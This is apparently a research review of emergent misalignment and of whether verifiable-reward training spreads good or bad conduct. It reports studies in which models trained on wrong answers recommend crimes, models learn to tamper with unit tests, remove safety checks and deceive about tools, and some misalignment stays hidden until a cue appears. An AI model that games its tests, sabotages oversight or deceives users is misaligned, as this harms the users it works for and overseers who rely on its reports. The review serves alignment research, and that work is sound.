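The researchers first fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong answers in eight subjects, including health, law, car maintenance and mathematics. The wrong answers made the model broadly misaligned in every subject, while the matching sets of right answers did not. After training on bad advice about car maintenance, for example, the model suggested that a user who needed money quickly rob a bank.

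In fine-tuning, the model imitates thousands of complete bad answers, so it may pick up the manner of whatever wrote them. Reinforcement learning gives it only a score, so it has much less to copy. Wang and colleagues therefore used reinforcement learning to train o3-mini, a reasoning model, on insecure code and on health, legal and car advice. One grader rewarded accurate answers and another inaccurate ones.

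The models rewarded for inaccurate answers became more misaligned as training continued. They also became less coherent, so the researchers reported results from the latest point when nearly all the answers still made sense. A version of o3-mini trained without safety data became substantially more misaligned than the ordinary version. This fits how reinforcement learning works, since it can only strengthen behaviour the model already shows some of the time.

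The graders were language models, so this wasn't strictly RLVR, but a program with a wrong answer key would reward the same behaviour. No developer would use such a key on purpose, but a checker that a model can cheat has a similar effect on some tasks, because it gives full marks to answers that don't solve them.

Training on ordinary mistakes seems to do less damage. Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong answers written by people, including failed solutions to mathematics problems. After excluding models that had become too incoherent, they found that fewer than 1 per cent of answers were misaligned. A few accidental errors in an answer key may therefore have little effect on a model's values, even if rewarding deliberate cheating has a large one.

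### A model that learned to cheat its tests

Wang and colleagues also studied a case much closer to RLVR. They used reinforcement learning to train two copies of a model from the o3-mini family on the same programming tasks. One copy's grader didn't detect when the model changed the unit tests, and by the end of training this copy tried to cheat about 80 per cent of the time. The other copy had a stricter grader and almost never tried to cheat.

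Both copies scored 0 per cent on the main test of misalignment, so the cheating had not produced a model that recommended crimes. The researchers then looked for less obvious changes:

- **Tool deception:** whether the model confidently answers a question that requires a tool it can't use.
- **Oversight sabotage:** whether it removes safety checks when they get in the way of its goal, such as making a program more efficient.
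- **Impossible facts:** whether it makes up answers about events after its training data ended.

During training, tool deception and oversight sabotage both rose in the copy that cheated and fell in the copy with the strict grader. Cheating did not make o3-mini do worse on the impossible-facts test, but a GPT-4o model fine-tuned on 6,000 examples of cheating did worse on all three tests than one fine-tuned on honest solutions.

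This is good evidence of spillover from a reward based on unit tests. The two copies had the same starting point and the same kind of tasks, so their different graders probably caused the difference in their honesty. But Wang and colleagues compared only one model under each grader, and another pair might have differed less.

The improvement under the strict grader is also some of the best evidence that correctness training can make a model more honest. The effect may not be general, though. Yin and colleagues found that a smaller model made up tools more often as it learned school mathematics from an answer key, even though it had no tests to tamper with. The models and tasks were different, and it isn't known which difference mattered.

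### Why a narrow fault might spread

To find out why wrong answers had such a broad effect, Wang and colleagues examined GPT-4o's internal activations with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks the activations into features, many of which respond to a recognisable kind of text. The researchers selected the 1,000 features, out of 2.1 million, whose activity on the test questions had increased most after training on wrong answers. They then strengthened or weakened these features to see which affected the model's behaviour.

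Ten features had a strong effect. The strongest, which the researchers called the "toxic persona" feature, responds to quotations from morally dubious characters in the pretraining text. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Several of the other features respond to sarcasm, including sarcastic bad advice.

Wang and colleagues explain the spread by the many characters a model learns to imitate from its pretraining text. Some of these characters are more likely than others to give harmful or wrong advice, and rewarding such advice strengthens them, along with the rest of their behaviour. In the reinforcement learning experiments, the model mentioned a "bad boy" persona in some of its chains of thought before giving a bad answer.

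The reweighting theorem shows how large this effect could be. Suppose a model answers as an ordinary assistant 99 per cent of the time and as a malicious character 1 per cent of the time. A grader rewards wrong answers, which the malicious character gives in 90 per cent of cases and the assistant in 10 per cent. With β at 0.2, the odds of the malicious character answering rather than the assistant rise by a factor of e⁴, or about 55, and its share rises from 1 to 35.5 per cent. The theorem covers only the training prompts, but if the same internal features produce the character everywhere, its share will rise on other prompts too.

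Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) dispute this account in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*. They fine-tuned open models on insecure code or on bad medical, financial or sports advice, then tested them on 822 other prompts. Before fine-tuning, they used the original model's activations to measure how close each prompt was to the training data. The closer a prompt was, the more malicious the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and malice.

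Distance should not matter so much if training simply switched the model to an evil character. Li and colleagues found no such pattern when they instead used a system prompt to give a model an evil persona. The training data's format also mattered. Rewriting advice as code, or code as advice, without changing the content roughly halved the rate of misalignment on average.

They also found that the datasets changed the models in different ways. In one model, the internal directions associated with misalignment were very similar after medical and financial training (cosine similarity 0.77), but the directions for medical advice and insecure code were almost unrelated (−0.04). Removing the insecure-code direction from the medically trained model made it more misaligned.

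This is a serious problem for the idea of a single evil character, but less of one for the experiments by Wang and colleagues, who had also found different mixtures of features after training on code and on advice. Both accounts fit the gradient formula for spillover, but they imply different prompts to worry about. If spillover depends on distance, cheating on code should mostly affect situations that resemble coding, so a test made up of ordinary conversation is a poor way to look for the damage.

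Internal features might reveal the damage earlier than such a test. In mixtures of good and bad data, the toxic persona feature became more active when 5 per cent of the examples were bad, but misaligned answers appeared only at 25 per cent for health advice and 75 per cent for code. The feature was also more active in the GPT-4o model that had learned to cheat, even though that model scored 0 per cent on the main test.

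### Restoring a model with correct answers

Wang and colleagues then took the version of GPT-4o that had become misaligned after training on insecure code and tried to reverse the misalignment by fine-tuning it on secure code. After 35 steps with four examples each, only 0.1 per cent of its answers to the test questions were misaligned, and this came from a single ambiguous case. When they used correct health advice instead, the figure was 0.5 per cent.

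Retraining made every kind of bad behaviour less common on a wider range of tests, but some kinds were still above their original level after 180 steps. The model retrained on health advice also wrote insecure code more often than the one retrained on secure code.

This experiment comes closest to the test of anchoring proposed earlier, because the researchers damaged the model before training it on correct answers. The model's answers about crime and power recovered, even though the secure code contained no lessons on those subjects.

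However, the researchers used supervised fine-tuning, and RLVR might work differently. The correct examples in their experiments came from GPT-4o, so the damaged model was imitating complete answers from an undamaged version of itself. With RLVR, it would have no good answers to copy and would learn only from whether its own answers passed the check.

The checker might not even give better answers higher scores. An insecure program usually works. For example, a program that stores passwords unprotected still lets users log in, so it passes a test that checks only whether they can.

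Suppose the malicious character now accounts for 35.5 per cent of the model's answers, and the developers switch to a checker that rewards only right answers. If the character passes 10 per cent of the time and the ordinary assistant passes 90 per cent, then by the reweighting theorem the character's share falls to 1 per cent, where it began. But if both write working code equally often, its share stays at 35.5 per cent. In this simplified model, RLVR could therefore restore good conduct only if bad conduct goes with wrong answers on the training tasks.

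In the experiment, training on insecure code caused the damage, and training on secure code or correct advice repaired it. A model that has learned to flatter its users might still do arithmetic correctly, so it isn't clear that training on correct answers would make it flatter them less.

### How the model interprets the act

Training a model on the same insecure code can have very different effects, depending on why the user seems to want the code. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes two controls from the original study of emergent misalignment. One trained the model to answer the same requests with secure code. The other, the "educational" control, trained it to give the same insecure code, but to users who asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as a class on computer security. Neither control made the model broadly misaligned on the original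 tests.

The educational control suggests that insecure code alone doesn't cause the damage. A model that gives it to an unsuspecting user is acting like someone who wants to harm them, while a model that gives it to a teacher is being helpful. Betley and colleagues proposed that training makes a model broadly malicious only when the model's act is hard to explain without malice.

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) turned a similar idea into a training method in *Inoculation Prompting*. They add to the training examples an instruction that asks for the unwanted trait, then remove the instruction when they test the model. In a simple demonstration, they trained GPT-4.1 on answers in capitalised Spanish with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish." Without the instruction, the trained model answered in English but still often used capitals.

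Tan and colleagues used the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant." when training a model on insecure code. This greatly reduced emergent misalignment, although the model still learned to write insecure code. An instruction that accurately described the errors in the code also worked, but a similar one that didn't mention them did not. The researchers think the instruction makes the bad behaviour less surprising, so training does less to change how the model behaves in general.

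Training on answers that expressed unusual but harmless tastes, such as a liking for solos on an out-of-tune recorder, also caused some emergent misalignment, and the same instruction worked there too. If interpretation explains this, the model must have associated odd tastes with malice, which seems less natural than associating insecure code with malice. Training on any unusual behaviour may weaken the model's normal role as an assistant.

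These experiments all used supervised fine-tuning, but MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) tested the method in reinforcement learning at Anthropic. According to a summary by Dubiński and colleagues, models that had learned to cheat became misaligned in other ways, and telling them during training that cheating was acceptable reduced this misalignment by 75 to 90 per cent. Anthropic has since started using the method to train Claude.

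This is important evidence for RLVR because it comes from a realistic training process. It also shows that cheating can spread further than it did in OpenAI's o3-mini, although the two companies used different tests. If the explanation is right, the reward alone doesn't determine what a model learns from cheating, since earning the same reward by cheating has different effects depending on whether the prompt allows the cheat.

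### Misalignment that waits for a cue

These remedies may hide some of the misalignment instead of removing it. Dubiński and colleagues tested fine-tuned models on the usual questions, then added cues that resembled the training data. One cue told the model to format its answer as Python code, even though the questions had nothing to do with programming.

Mixing good data with bad was the least reliable remedy. Even when insecure code made up 90 per cent of GPT-4o's training examples, fewer than 0.4 per cent of its answers to the usual questions were misaligned. With the Python cue, the figure rose to 25.0 per cent, and it was still 22.3 per cent with the cue when only a fifth of the examples contained insecure code.

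The cue doesn't have to involve code. The researchers trained another model on recipes, a fifth of which were fish recipes containing poison. The model gave misaligned answers 8.7 per cent of the time when a user said they were bored on a fishing trip, but never when the user said they were bored on a road trip.

Retraining on good data afterwards worked much better. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned a misaligned GPT-4o on 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless conversation. With the Python cue, 0.41 per cent of its answers were still misaligned, about ten times the rate without the cue. Even so, that rate is low, so the recovery Wang and colleagues saw was probably mostly real.

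A larger effect remained in Anthropic's models. After MacDiarmid and colleagues gave their cheating models ordinary safety training, misalignment disappeared in tests that resembled conversations, but up to 70 per cent of it remained on tasks where the model acted as an agent. This is roughly what we would expect if the effects of training depend on how closely a situation resembles the training data.

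Inoculation has a similar weakness. After training on the educational examples, GPT-4.1 behaved well on the usual questions, but 7.1 per cent of its answers were misaligned when the questions came with a note about preparing a class. The figure for GPT-4o was only 0.3 per cent. Models that had learned insecure code under the "malicious, evil assistant" instruction could become misaligned even under harmless instructions, including one to be "a maximally truth-seeking AI". The truth-seeking instruction did not make the original model misaligned.

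The problem may be smaller in reinforcement learning, where the model learns from its own answers and usually reasons before giving them. Dubiński and colleagues imitated each of these conditions with supervised fine-tuning, using models trained to give false answers to trivia questions. They then repeated the training instruction during the test:

| Change to the fine-tuning data | Model | Misaligned before the change (%) | Misaligned after the change (%) |
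|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own answers instead of another model's | GPT-4.1 | 21.6 | 11.6 |
| Reasoning added to the answers | DeepSeek-V3.1 | 6.3 | 3.1 |

Both changes helped, but neither removed the misalignment. The researchers did not test reinforcement learning itself, so it isn't clear how much hidden misalignment reinforcement learning would leave. To find any that remains, developers would need to test a model in situations that resemble the tasks where it could have cheated.

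### Whether the models trained for too long

Another objection is that emergent misalignment comes from excessive training. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) took 12 open models, with 4 to 671 billion parameters, and fine-tuned one version of each on insecure code and another on secure code. They ran the experiment twice for each model and counted a model as misaligned if the insecure-code version behaved significantly worse. Only two models showed the effect both times, and three more showed it once.

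The effect usually appeared late in training. In five of the seven affected runs, the researchers could have stopped training before any significant misalignment and kept at least 90 per cent of what the model had learned about writing insecure code. They couldn't inspect intermediate versions of GPT-4o, but training it at a much lower learning rate reduced its misalignment by 76.5 per cent and preserved nearly all of the skill.

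Training on bad medical advice, by contrast, made all 12 models misaligned, and stopping early never prevented this without losing more than a tenth of the skill. The misalignment test covered topics such as harm and safety, which are much closer to reckless medical advice than to insecure code. Overtraining may therefore explain some of the spread of misalignment from one subject to a distant one, but it doesn't explain the medical results.

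Early stopping also offers limited reassurance about RLVR. It helps when developers want a model to learn a narrow skill without its side effects, but they don't want a model to learn to cheat at all. If they haven't noticed that a test is faulty, they have no reason to stop, and the rising reward will look like progress. The risk may also be greater for the largest models, since the two models that were consistently misaligned after training on insecure code both had more than 200 billion parameters.

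## Whether good conduct spreads from correct answers or only from graded conduct

When a copy of o3-mini learned to cheat its unit tests, it also became more deceptive in situations that the tests didn't cover. Verifiable rewards would improve a model's values only if good habits spread in the same way, from correct answers to honest and considerate behaviour. Otherwise, developers get good conduct only by rewarding it. An OpenAI experiment from June 2026 bears directly on this because it compared models whose training differed in only a small part of the data.

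### Rewarding conduct in a twentieth of the data

Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, chose 15 traits, including truthfulness, fairness, openness to correction and caution about irreversible harm. A language model then wrote conversations that each put one trait under pressure in one of 12 domains, such as health, law, engineering or mathematics. Each conversation has its own rubric. In one example, a user is about to publish a blog post about turmeric for Crohn's disease but can't find a clinical trial that the assistant cited earlier. An answer scores higher if it plainly withdraws the claim and doesn't invent another source.

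The researchers trained one model with reinforcement learning on a mixture of 5 per cent trait conversations and 95 per cent standard data. They trained a baseline model from the same starting point, with equal computing power, on standard data only.

They then ran both models on 53 other tests, including tests of deception, reward hacking, safety and the quality of health advice. The trait-trained model did better on 44 of them, with an average gain of 9.1 percentage points across all 53. The improvement was statistically significant on 30 tests, and the decline was significant on 3. In one example, a user wanted to improve a program that detects attacks on people's identity, and the only check was whether the program reached a high accuracy score. The baseline suggested making the scoring function return a constant so that the check would pass, while the trait-trained model suggested ways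 to build a better program.

The most striking result came from a model whose extra 5 per cent consisted only of health conversations. It beat the baseline on 17 of 19 tests that had nothing to do with health. These are four of them, with higher scores for better conduct:

| Test | Baseline | Health-only trait training |
|---|---|---|
| Not cheating on impossible coding tasks | 0.136 | 0.400 |
| Not deceiving in the chain of thought | 0.595 | 0.663 |
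| Questions about the model's values and goals | 0.940 | 0.983 |
| General misalignment | 0.840 | 0.877 |

Chance could explain the last difference, but probably not the other three. In a summary on OpenAI's research blog, Jagadeesh and colleagues say this result surprised them at first. It mirrors the emergent misalignment seen after training on bad health advice. The effect also worked in the other direction, as a model trained on the traits without any health or science conversations still gave better health advice than the baseline.

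Results differed across measures of cheating. In a separate check, the model trained on all 12 domains cheated on impossible coding tasks almost as often as the baseline (47.3 against 49.7 per cent).

### What the standard training did not provide

The baseline is the more informative model for the question of verifiable rewards. It had slightly more standard training than the others, so it should have scored at least as well if standard training were enough to produce this level of conduct. It scored worse on most tests. On one test of deceptive tool use, it misbehaved in 91.3 per cent of cases, compared with 67.8 per cent for the trait-trained model.

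Both models had standard training, so the difference between them measures only what the trait data added. It doesn't show that standard training made the baseline's conduct worse or had no effect on it.

The standard training wasn't necessarily RLVR either. Jagadeesh and colleagues don't say how much of the standard data a checker graded. The training may have included learned rewards for helpfulness or safety as well as a lot of mathematics and code. The experiment therefore shows that OpenAI's usual mixture left a gap that a small amount of graded conduct could partly fill, but it can't show how a model trained only against checkers would behave.

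In a further control, the researchers trained another model on the same trait conversations but rewarded it for general helpfulness and following instructions. It showed no significant improvement over the baseline on any of 10 representative tests, while the model trained with the trait reward improved significantly on 7 of them. Practice on difficult conversations was therefore not enough without a reward that favoured the traits. This counts against the idea that any sensible reward will improve conduct as a side effect, although the control rewarded helpfulness rather than correctness.

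The o3-mini copy with the strict grader became less deceptive with tools after training on programming tasks. Even this training graded a small piece of conduct, because the grader gave no reward for tampering, so the model couldn't gain by passing off a cheat as a solution. On this reading, both OpenAI experiments suggest that honesty spreads when the reward depends on some form of honesty. Training with an ordinary answer key for arithmetic doesn't reward honesty in the same way, because there is usually nothing to tamper with.

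More frequent refusals explain part of the gain from trait training. The trait-trained model refused 23.9 per cent of prompts in the conduct tests, compared with the baseline's 13.2 per cent. In everyday conversations, refusals rose from 1.5 to 2.7 per cent. Among prompts that both models answered, the trait-trained model still did better on 19 of 20 tests, by 0.110 on average on a scale from 0 to 1.

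However, 7 of those 20 tests measured the traits the researchers had trained. The average gain on the other 13 works out to about 0.06, with almost no gain on chain-of-thought deception or on a test of scheming. Refusals may therefore account for much of the improvement on those two tests. The gain on impossible coding tasks was 0.218 even without refusals, so it needs another explanation.

The trait data didn't seem to reduce the model's skills. Its score rose by 4.7 percentage points on a set of hard science questions and by 7.1 points on SWE-bench Pro, the coding benchmark with the faulty tests. A 4.8-point rise in competition mathematics was within the range of chance. The science and coding gains would be surprising if the trait data only replaced useful practice. They may be real side effects of training on conduct, or the two training runs may have differed by luck. The error bars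 cover variation between test answers but not between repeated training runs, so they can't rule out luck for the conduct scores either. Still, luck would be unlikely to explain similar gains in separate models trained on different trait data.

### Whether reinforcement learning makes conduct harder to undo

Verifiable rewards might also make a model's values harder to change later without improving them. Jagadeesh and colleagues tested how well good conduct survived further training by fine-tuning two models on bad medical advice. One had been through reinforcement learning with the trait data, and the other had been through none. The table shows how far each score fell on tests outside medicine.

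| Test | No reinforcement learning | Reinforcement learning with trait data |
|---|---|---|
| General misalignment | −0.36 | −0.08 |
| Questions about the model's values and goals | −0.46 | −0.07 |
| Following OpenAI's written rules for its models | −0.27 | −0.16 |

The trait-trained model was much more resistant, but this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the trait data. The researchers didn't use the equal-compute baseline here, and they acknowledge that a large amount of any reinforcement learning might make a model's existing conduct harder to change.

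If so, RLVR might protect good values from later damage. It would presumably protect bad values as well, since it would entrench whatever values the model already had. A lot of mathematics training would then make a flattering model's flattery harder to remove. Fine-tuning the baseline on the same bad advice would show whether standard reinforcement learning gives any of this protection.

To test resistance to harmful prompts, the researchers told both the baseline and the trait-trained model to act as a bad medical adviser, then measured their average scores on five sets of health and mental health questions. The baseline's score fell by 0.251, from 0.395 to 0.144, while the trait-trained model's fell by 0.119, from 0.455 to about 0.336. Both improved by about the same amount when told to act as a careful adviser. Standard training alone therefore didn't give a model as much resistance to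 bad instructions as trait training did, though it might still affect resistance to fine-tuning.

### How training one trait changes others

OpenAI trained many good traits together. Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, instead strengthened one trait at a time and measured the effect on 23 others. Their 24 traits include honesty and humility, cooperation, power-seeking, flattery and willingness to help harm someone. They used four methods:

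- an instruction in the system prompt
- eight examples in the prompt
- supervised fine-tuning on 50 example answers
- GRPO, with another language model's score for the trait as the reward

The reward in the GRPO runs was a model's judgment of the trait, so the runs show how graded conduct spreads. None used a checker, so they don't measure the side effects of RLVR. They were also short, with at most 15 steps of 80 answers each.

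A judge scored every answer from 0 to 100. Hunter and colleagues converted the scores to log-odds, averaged them over a trait's test questions, and divided by the standard deviation across questions. If z_B is the result for trait B, the spillover from trait A is

$$S(A \to B) = z_B(\text{after strengthening } A) - z_B(\text{before})$$

For example, a rise in the judge's score from 50 to 80 adds about 1.37 to the log-odds. If the standard deviation were 1.5, the spillover would be 0.91.

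Across 237 successful runs, the other traits typically changed, up or down, by about a quarter as much as the intended one (a median ratio of 0.27). This is strong evidence that training one kind of behaviour also changes others, at least for traits of this kind. But mathematics may be further from honesty than most of these traits are from one another.

Fine-tuning on good conduct sometimes made other traits worse. Supervised fine-tuning on cooperation made models more willing to comply with harmful requests (+0.84, averaged over three models) and more punitive (+0.62). It also made them less agreeable and less caring towards the user (−0.52 each). Fine-tuning on virtue ethics, which judges actions by the character they express, made models more spiteful (+0.56).

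Part of the rise in harmful compliance may have been unrelated to cooperation. When Hunter and colleagues fine-tuned the model Qwen3.5-9B on other traits, its compliance with harmful requests rose by 0.56 on average, and even training on neutral material raised it by 0.15. Across the traits, this general drift was strongly towards the base model, the version before assistant training (a rank correlation of 0.88). So fine-tuning on almost anything may partly undo a model's training as an assistant. That would fit the loss of refusals after fine-tuning on worked solutions, although that loss was far larger than a little neutral training would explain.

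Fine-tuning models to sound certain lowered their agreeableness by 2.2 on average, a very large effect on this scale. This side effect could matter for correctness training, which often teaches models to answer when they should abstain. If a checker's reward makes a model more certain, it might also change the model's manner towards users, but Hunter and colleagues didn't test this.

The gradient formula implies that spillover is symmetric for small, equal pushes. In tests, predictions based on symmetry had a rank correlation of 0.56 with the measured spillover for GRPO, but only 0.18 for supervised fine-tuning. Symmetry may therefore be a useful guide to spillover in reinforcement learning.

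If training effects between skill and conduct run both ways, and OpenAI's trait data really raised the coding score, then coding practice should also improve conduct a little. But the baseline had a larger amount of standard training and still behaved worse, so any such improvement was probably small compared with the benefit of grading conduct directly.

Good conduct also seems to be several qualities rather than one that training can turn up or down. In the spillover data, honesty and humility tended to rise and fall with cooperation and rule-based ethics, while agreeableness and care for the user belonged to a separate group. This may help explain why OpenAI got broad gains from training on 15 varied traits, while training on cooperation alone had mixed results. The models and methods also differed greatly, and Hunter and colleagues used only one random seed for each run.

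### Reasoning models in cooperation games

Another way to look for a link is to test whether models that are better at mathematics and code also behave better. These studies usually compare finished models, so they can show whether skill and conduct are correlated, but not whether training for one improved the other.

Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, had seven copies of a model play 15 rounds of a public goods game. Each player gets 20 tokens per round and decides how many to put into a common pot. The game multiplies the pot by 1.6 and divides it equally among the players in the group, so with N players who contribute c₁ to c_N, player i ends the stage with

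$$\pi_i = (20 - c_i) + \frac{1.6}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} c_j$$

If all seven players contribute everything to one pot, each gets 32 tokens. If one keeps its tokens while the others contribute everything, it gets about 47.4 and they get about 27.4. A player does best by contributing nothing, but if they all do that, each ends up with only 20. In every round, players could also choose a group whose members could spend a separate allowance of 20 tokens to reward or punish one another. The prompts didn't give the models a goal.

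A player that contributed 5 tokens or fewer counted as a free-rider:

| Model | Average contribution (tokens) | Free-riders (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51 |
| o3-mini, low reasoning | 9.3 | 7 |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 11.1 | 0 |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | 12.6 | 30 |

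The four ordinary models cooperated more than any of the reasoning models. One o1-mini player wrote that contributing nothing would maximise its own payoff, which is the textbook answer for a purely self-interested player. A model trained on problems with answer keys might treat the game as another problem to solve, but this explanation is a guess.

The three o3-mini rows come from the same model with different amounts of reasoning. Average contributions rose with more reasoning, while free-riding disappeared at the medium setting and returned at the high one. The high setting and o1-preview each had only one run. The study therefore gives no clear evidence that more reasoning makes a given model more selfish, and it doesn't compare any model before and after RLVR.

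Some of the ordinary models' generosity may also have come from confusion. Part of Llama's justification for a full contribution was that it would increase its own payoff, but without rewards or punishments, contributing lowers a player's payoff in that round.

In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (de Melo, Feng and colleagues, 2026), however, newer reasoning models were at least as cooperative overall as older models, but highly selective about which partners they cooperated with. Each model played 20 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against a scripted partner. Each player got 5 points if both cooperated and 3 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 7 and the other got 2. Claude 4.6 Sonnet, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 cooperated in 52 to 57 per cent of rounds, compared with 43 to 57 per cent for Claude 3.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o. The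 newer models cooperated in 91.2 per cent of rounds with a generous partner and 17.7 per cent with an exploitative one.

To check whether the models understood the game, the researchers also had them play a version in which cooperating is always best for the player. The older models cooperated only about 60 per cent of the time, while the newer ones always did. Better reasoning therefore seems to go with better understanding of the game, which is a capability. Better understanding increased cooperation in this version because cooperating was in the player's own interest.

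The last round of the prisoner's dilemma comes closer to testing values, because a player can take two extra points from a generous partner without risking retaliation. Claude 4.6 always cooperated in that round, while GPT-5.2 always defected. Gemini 3 always cooperated if the partner had a good reputation, and otherwise took account of the partner's reputation and facial expressions. All three had played the easier game perfectly, so a difference in basic understanding probably doesn't explain their choices here.

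This is good evidence that skilled reasoning doesn't determine how a model treats a partner it can safely exploit. The difference must come from something else in the models' development, but the experiment can't show what, because the older and newer models also differ in training data, scale, human feedback and safety tuning, as de Melo and colleagues point out.

### Mathematical skill and moral reasoning

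A model that reasons well about mathematics might reason better about right and wrong, even if it doesn't always act accordingly. MoReBench (Chiu et al., 2025) tests moral reasoning with 1,000 dilemmas. Philosophers wrote a rubric of relevant considerations for each dilemma, and another model grades answers against it. Leading models did worse than their creators expected from such capable systems.

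In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) think these scores underrate the models. A good essay on a dilemma develops an argument and doesn't need to mention every relevant fact, but the rubric deducts credit for each one the essay omits. Zhu and Lazar therefore had models write rubrics, as the philosophers had, and measured how much of the human rubric each model's version covered. The results below are percentages for the same 100 cases.

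| Model | Open-ended answer | Model's own rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.9 | 83.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 70.9 | 89.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 68.2 | 88.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 58.4 | 83.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 54.4 | 81.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 54.1 | 85.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53.5 | 86.2 |

Llama 3.1 8B covered more of the human rubrics than Gemini 2.5 Pro, although Gemini is far better at mathematics. So recognising what matters in a moral dilemma doesn't seem to require much mathematical skill, and a small model can probably learn it from human text. But the measure may also be too easy, since a model with 3 billion parameters covered 81 per cent of the points. Broad criteria such as considering everyone affected may earn a lot of credit.

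The larger models had a clear advantage in open-ended answers, where they had to organise the considerations into an argument. Reasoning practice might help with that, but these models also had more of nearly every other kind of training. The scores also depend heavily on how people write the rubrics. Zhu and Lazar found that 44 per cent of the human rubrics broke MoReBench's own rule that criteria should be general. Rewriting them raised the models' scores by an average of 18.4 points, which is as large as the widest gap between any two models in the table.

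Even an excellent analysis shows only a capability, and models that talk themselves into harmful answers often recognise the harm first.

OpenAI's trait study compares skill and conduct more directly. Jagadeesh and colleagues collected 13 OpenAI models' scores on 33 tests, including MoReBench and tests of deception, flattery and reward hacking. They also gave each model a capability score based on science questions, competition mathematics and coding. If the same skill produced good results on all the conduct tests, a model that did well on one should usually do well on the others, and this correlation should disappear after subtracting the part of each score that capability predicts.

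The average rank correlation between two conduct tests was weak, at 0.107, and it fell to 0.063 after adjustment for capability. Skill in checkable subjects may therefore explain part of the correlation. But all 13 models came from one company, which may have changed its safety training as its models became more skilled, so the drop could reflect that change rather than skill itself.
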